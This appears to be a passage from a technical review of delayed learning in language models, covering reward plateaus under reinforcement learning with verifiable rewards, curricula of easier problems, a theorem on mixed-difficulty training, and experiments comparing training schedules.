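The lags in OLMoE and in the grammar models arose during pre-training. Researchers can use them to study when an ability appears and what changes inside the model at about that time, but not to determine whether pre-training shortens the delay on a later task. That requires comparing networks that start the same task from different points.

Researchers could make such a comparison at many amounts of pre-training by fine-tuning each saved OLMoE checkpoint, along with an untrained copy of the model, on one small dataset that produces grokking. If the delay shrank with more pre-training, that would be much stronger evidence than a lag within a single run, though it would not show which part of pre-training mattered.

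Transferring a single part of a trained model, as Zucchet and colleagues did with attention patterns, can narrow down the cause of the late improvement. In the grammar models, for example, researchers could give a new network the attention patterns of a model that already handles unexposed phrases, and see whether the gap between exposed and unexposed phrases closes. If the gap remained, the attention changes that Muckatira and colleagues observed would be more likely to accompany the late improvement than to cause it.

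## Reinforcement learning on language models, where success follows a long plateau

Language models can also fail for a long time and then improve suddenly during reinforcement learning, and some researchers call this grokking too. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several attempts at each problem and a program checks them. A correct attempt usually earns a reward of 1, and an incorrect one earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The model is never trained on a correct answer unless it produces one itself.

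### Why hard problems give no signal

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. In its simplest version, an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one of 16 attempts is right, it scores 15/16 and each of the others scores −1/16. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0, so the problem does not change the model.

Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that 16 attempts at a problem all fail is 0.9999¹⁶, or 0.9984, so about 998 problems in 1,000 give no reward and therefore no signal. With 48 problems in each training step, about 93% of steps contain no correct attempt.

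The signal becomes more frequent as the model improves, and this alone can produce a sudden rise. In a simplified model, a single adjustable number *z* sets the probability of success, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If training follows the gradient of the average reward, then

d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Raising *p* from 0.01% to 1% takes about 9,900 units of time, while raising it from 1% to 50% takes only about 110. On an ordinary graph, this looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough, although *p* rises throughout. Starting at 0.1% instead of 0.01% makes the process about ten times shorter. Pre-training or easier tasks could therefore shorten the plateau just by making the first successes more common.

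### How this differs from a memorisation phase

A reward plateau does not fit the usual definition of grokking, given for example in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), because accuracy is near zero on the training problems too. The model therefore has no memorised solution to replace, and the delay between fitting and generalising could be close to zero even when the model takes a very long time to generalise. Balanced parities are a closer comparison than modular addition, because they also give the learner almost no signal at the start.

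In both the memorisation phase and the reward plateau, earlier training helps if it supplies something the new task needs, but it has to be counted in the total training. A model can also make progress in either one while its accuracy stays flat. The critical data size and the effect of weight decay on memorised answers explain why a network stops relying on memorisation, but memorisation is not what holds the model back during the reward plateau. Rewards for partly correct attempts have no direct equivalent in modular addition, because every training example already includes the full answer. A method that shortens a reward plateau may therefore not shorten a memorisation phase.

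### Tasks the pre-trained model could not solve

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied such a plateau using DELTA, their set of synthetic programming problems. The main task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions written in it during pre-training. In the HAS problem family, a factory must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

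Before reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. With 12,800 failures, its average success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,000, so it may have been able to solve the problems very occasionally. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other HAS problems with different rewards.

| Reward | Result |
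|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs |
| Share of tests passed at first, then all or nothing | Below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The partial rewards made complete successes common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work, although they did not teach the model to solve the problems. Each step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems, so even a 0.2% success rate would give one or two correct programs per step. The trained model also solved the test problems, so it had learned a general method rather than the answers to its training problems.

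Sun and colleagues interpret the sudden rise as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. Steady growth from rare successes would look much the same, as the simplified calculation shows. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale would help distinguish the two, because steady growth would be visible long before the jump.

They tried two ways to shorten the 450 steps. The first was experience replay, in which they saved the model's correct programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, but accuracy then rose more slowly than without replay, so whether replay saves time depends on the accuracy level used to define success. The second was to give the model feedback about failed tests so that it could continue its attempt. This also brought the jump forward but made training less stable.

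### Easier tasks before the target

Sun and colleagues also replaced the partial rewards with a curriculum. The model first trained on three basic Manufactoria families and then on one of two intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR, before moving to HAS. The two intermediate families were about equally difficult for existing models, but training on REGEX led to near-complete success on HAS, while performance stayed low after COMPR.

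REGEX problems require tapes that match a pattern, which is close to finding a sequence. COMPR problems treat the colours as binary digits and test, for example, whether the number is at least 27. The model apparently needed earlier practice with a similar method, not just practice at an intermediate difficulty. Furuta and colleagues saw something similar in modular arithmetic, where an embedding from addition helped with subtraction but hindered multiplication. However, REGEX and COMPR are the only two intermediate families compared, and the listed settings use a single random seed.

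Partial rewards do not always help either. On PREPEND, a harder family, the share of tests passed rose slightly and levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. On REGEX, where the model already succeeded occasionally, 100 steps of partial rewards made later training faster and steadier.

In these runs, a thousand steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors, so the 450-step plateau lasted roughly 32 hours. Sun and colleagues do not compare the total compute used by the curriculum with that used by partial rewards.

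### Where the learned skill transferred

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA, in which the model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. It trained on basic versions of six families, covering features such as rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity. It had some initial success on these problems, so training used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Accuracy on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The trained model then attempted new problems without further training:

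| Test problems | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|
| Same families, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same families, easy level | 50–75% |
| Same families, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same families, hard level | below 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths | near zero |

The success on combined features is striking because the model had almost never solved such problems before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs make combining features easier, since a model can join pieces of simulation code. Periodic paths require a different kind of solution, which the model did not learn from practice on ordinary motion. The table measures how much of the skill carried over immediately, not whether the trained model would have a shorter plateau if it then trained on the harder problems.

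### Which easy problems help

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports similar results on a graph task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was given a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and had to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The target graphs had ten branches of ten nodes each, and at first the model failed every time.

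Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods designed to give more informative feedback or encourage more varied attempts. Two of these score individual steps by checking whether attempts continued from that point succeed, so the scores are also zero when every continuation fails. The partial rewards in DELTA avoid this because a program can pass some tests without passing all of them.

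Prakash and Buvanesh also used stronger models to score the steps, which gave a non-zero signal for 50 to 60% of steps. The model still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters, so a non-zero signal is not enough unless it leads towards a solution.

Adding easier graphs worked without any change to the training method, but only with a suitable choice of graphs:

| Easy graphs added in equal proportion | Learned the target task? |
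|---|---|
| Two branches of five nodes | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | No |
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes |
| All three | Yes |

On graphs with two branches, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. On graphs with two-node paths, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. Both methods work on these easy graphs but not on the target problems. Graphs with five branches of five nodes require a search that also works on larger graphs, and a model trained on these alone solved about 65% of the target problems. That model could therefore start training on the target without a reward plateau.

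The mixture of all three succeeded without a schedule, so a researcher did not need to know in advance which easy graphs would help. But the mixture has to contain some problems the model can solve. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) points out that reordering a collection of entirely unsolved problems still leaves groups in which every attempt fails. It gives the model part of a teacher's solution so that some attempts succeed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) likewise found that models improved more on problems they could solve within a limited number of attempts than on persistently unsolved ones.

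### A theorem on mixed difficulty

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves when a mixture of easy and hard problems produces steady progress and when it produces plateaus. In the task it studies, a one-layer transformer receives a starting state and a list of *L* operations to apply in order. It writes down the state after each operation but earns a reward only if the last state is right. The transformer can already apply a single operation, so training only has to adjust its attention to select the next one.

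Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, the model solves a problem of length *L* with probability of about Δ^*L*. The signal for learning is proportional to

Δ^*L*(1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny when the model rarely completes the whole chain, and the second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

| Δ^*L*(1 − Δ) | *L* = 5 | *L* = 15 | *L* = 45 |
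|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Δ = 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| Δ = 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first, only the short problems give a useful signal. Learning them improves the same attention that longer problems need, so Δ rises for those too. For simplicity, the table uses the same Δ at every length, but in the theory Δ is lower for longer problems because attention is spread over more operations.

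If the next problems are only a few times longer, they begin to give a signal while the model is still learning from the shorter ones. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. If the next problems are much longer, the model has almost stopped learning from the short ones before the long ones give any signal. Progress is then very slow until the long problems become solvable, when their success rate jumps.

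The theorem measures the plateau from 99% success on one length to 1% success on the next. Suppose there are *d* possible states and each length is *R* times the previous one. Ignoring logarithms and a factor common to both cases, the plateau lasts

- about *d*^(*C* − 1) steps if *R* is large, and
- at most *d*^(*CR*/(*C* + *R*) − 1) steps if *R* is a constant of at least 2.

The frozen part of the network sets the constant *C*, which is also the shortest length in the mixture. With *C* = 10 and *R* = 2, for example, the exponents are 9 and about 0.67. "Large" means that *R* grows without limit as *d* grows, so the theorem does not determine whether a ratio of 5 is large for a particular model.

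A related result shows that the sparse reward causes the difficulty. When the model trains only on long problems, the initial signal shrinks exponentially with their length. Supervised training on the correct state after every operation avoids this barrier.

### What the theorem assumes and how well it matches experiments

The proof requires the operations to form a finite, simple, non-commutative group, in which their order matters. It also assumes that using the operations in the wrong order almost never gives the right answer by chance. The theorem's problems differ only in length, whereas hard problems in practice may need knowledge or methods that easy ones do not. Each update averages over all possible problems and attempts, so there is no fixed training set to memorise, and the theorem does not cover the risk that a small group of attempts contains no success.

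Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small transformer. With problem lengths of 5, 15 and 45 (a ratio of 3), success spread from shorter to longer problems with little interruption. With lengths of 5 and 35 (a ratio of 7), success on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout, which confirms the plateau but not the jump that should follow it. The operations also came from a cyclic group, in which order does not matter, so the experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions. Huang and colleagues expect this to have only a mild effect.

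They also trained two language models to multiply whole numbers, with a reward only for the exact answer. When the model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on one length at a time, it passed 90% on three- and four-digit numbers within 100 steps but stayed at zero on five-digit numbers for all 1,000 steps. Mixtures of lengths gave the pattern the theory predicts:

| Model | Small gaps, in digits | Large gaps, in digits |
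|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| 4 billion parameters | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With small gaps, the model began to succeed on each length soon after the previous one, and eventually had some success on the longest. With large gaps, it went through a long plateau before succeeding on the second length, and its success on the longest stayed at zero. For the larger model, part of this difference comes from the final task, since 18-digit multiplication is much harder than 10-digit. The smaller model's mixtures both end at nine digits, so they make a fairer comparison.

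### Curricula compared with random order

A random mixture that includes easy problems can therefore already act as a curriculum, which may explain why explicit schedules often add little. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles, using both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. No schedule gave a consistent gain over random order. The results for Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO are typical:

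| Arithmetic problems | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, the hardest trained | 39% | 90% | 91% |
| 10 steps, harder than any trained | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| 10 quantities, the hardest trained | 4% | 94% | 94% |
| 15 quantities, harder than any trained | 1% | 69% | 69% |

The model already had some success at every level it trained on. Even at a 4% success rate, about half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct one, so there was no long reward plateau for a curriculum to remove. Mordig and colleagues also gave every schedule the same number of updates and compared final accuracy. They acknowledge that a curriculum might change how quickly a model learns, but they did not measure this or test schedules that respond to the model's progress.

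*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also found no general advantage for a curriculum. Across four families of reasoning tasks, mixing difficulties uniformly did at least as well overall as moving through three blocks of difficulty, and a schedule with many blocks did no better. Returning to earlier problems mainly helped on easier problems.

Schedules that track the model's current ability have produced small gains. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three random seeds. They estimated each problem's difficulty from eight attempts and used a staged curriculum that moved gradually towards problems the model solved less often.

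| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, no curriculum | 64.4% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Only problems of medium difficulty | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to problems solved in 2 to 4 of 8 attempts | 65.9% |
| Staged, continued to problems solved in 1 to 3 of 8 attempts | 64.1% |

The best schedule gained 1.5 percentage points, and going one stage further erased the entire gain. The model already succeeded on about two thirds of attempts before training, so this experiment also provides little evidence about problems that start with no reward. The staged curriculum may require more compute than its number of updates suggests, because the model has to generate attempts at problems that the schedule then excludes.

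The difficulty estimates also went out of date. Of 270 tracked problems that started at medium difficulty, only 56 were still in that range at the end of an ordinary training run. Yet the fixed easy-to-hard order did better than no curriculum, so a schedule can still help when its difficulty estimates are outdated.

*Ladders of Thought* (Liu, Magelinski and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between orders, but used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The models trained on worked solutions written by a larger model, and on easier versions of the same questions in which some of the reasoning was already done. They learned fastest and finished with the highest accuracy under an adaptive schedule that favoured whichever difficulty level was producing the largest gains in validation accuracy. Training from hard to easy gave the worst results.

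It is less clear whether easy-to-hard order is better than random order. Models trained in easy-to-hard order had higher average accuracy across several mathematics tests, but those trained in random order learned faster on GSM8K validation problems and reached high accuracy on them. Including easier questions can also matter more than their order. In a separate test, adding versions of the questions with one reasoning step removed raised average accuracy from 10% to 39%, and adding versions with up to three steps removed raised it to 46%. Adding all the easier versions lowered it to 43%, perhaps because too much of the training data had become trivial. Every example included a worked solution, so the models had no reward plateau to escape, and the comparison of orders does not include the training accuracy needed to identify a memorisation phase.
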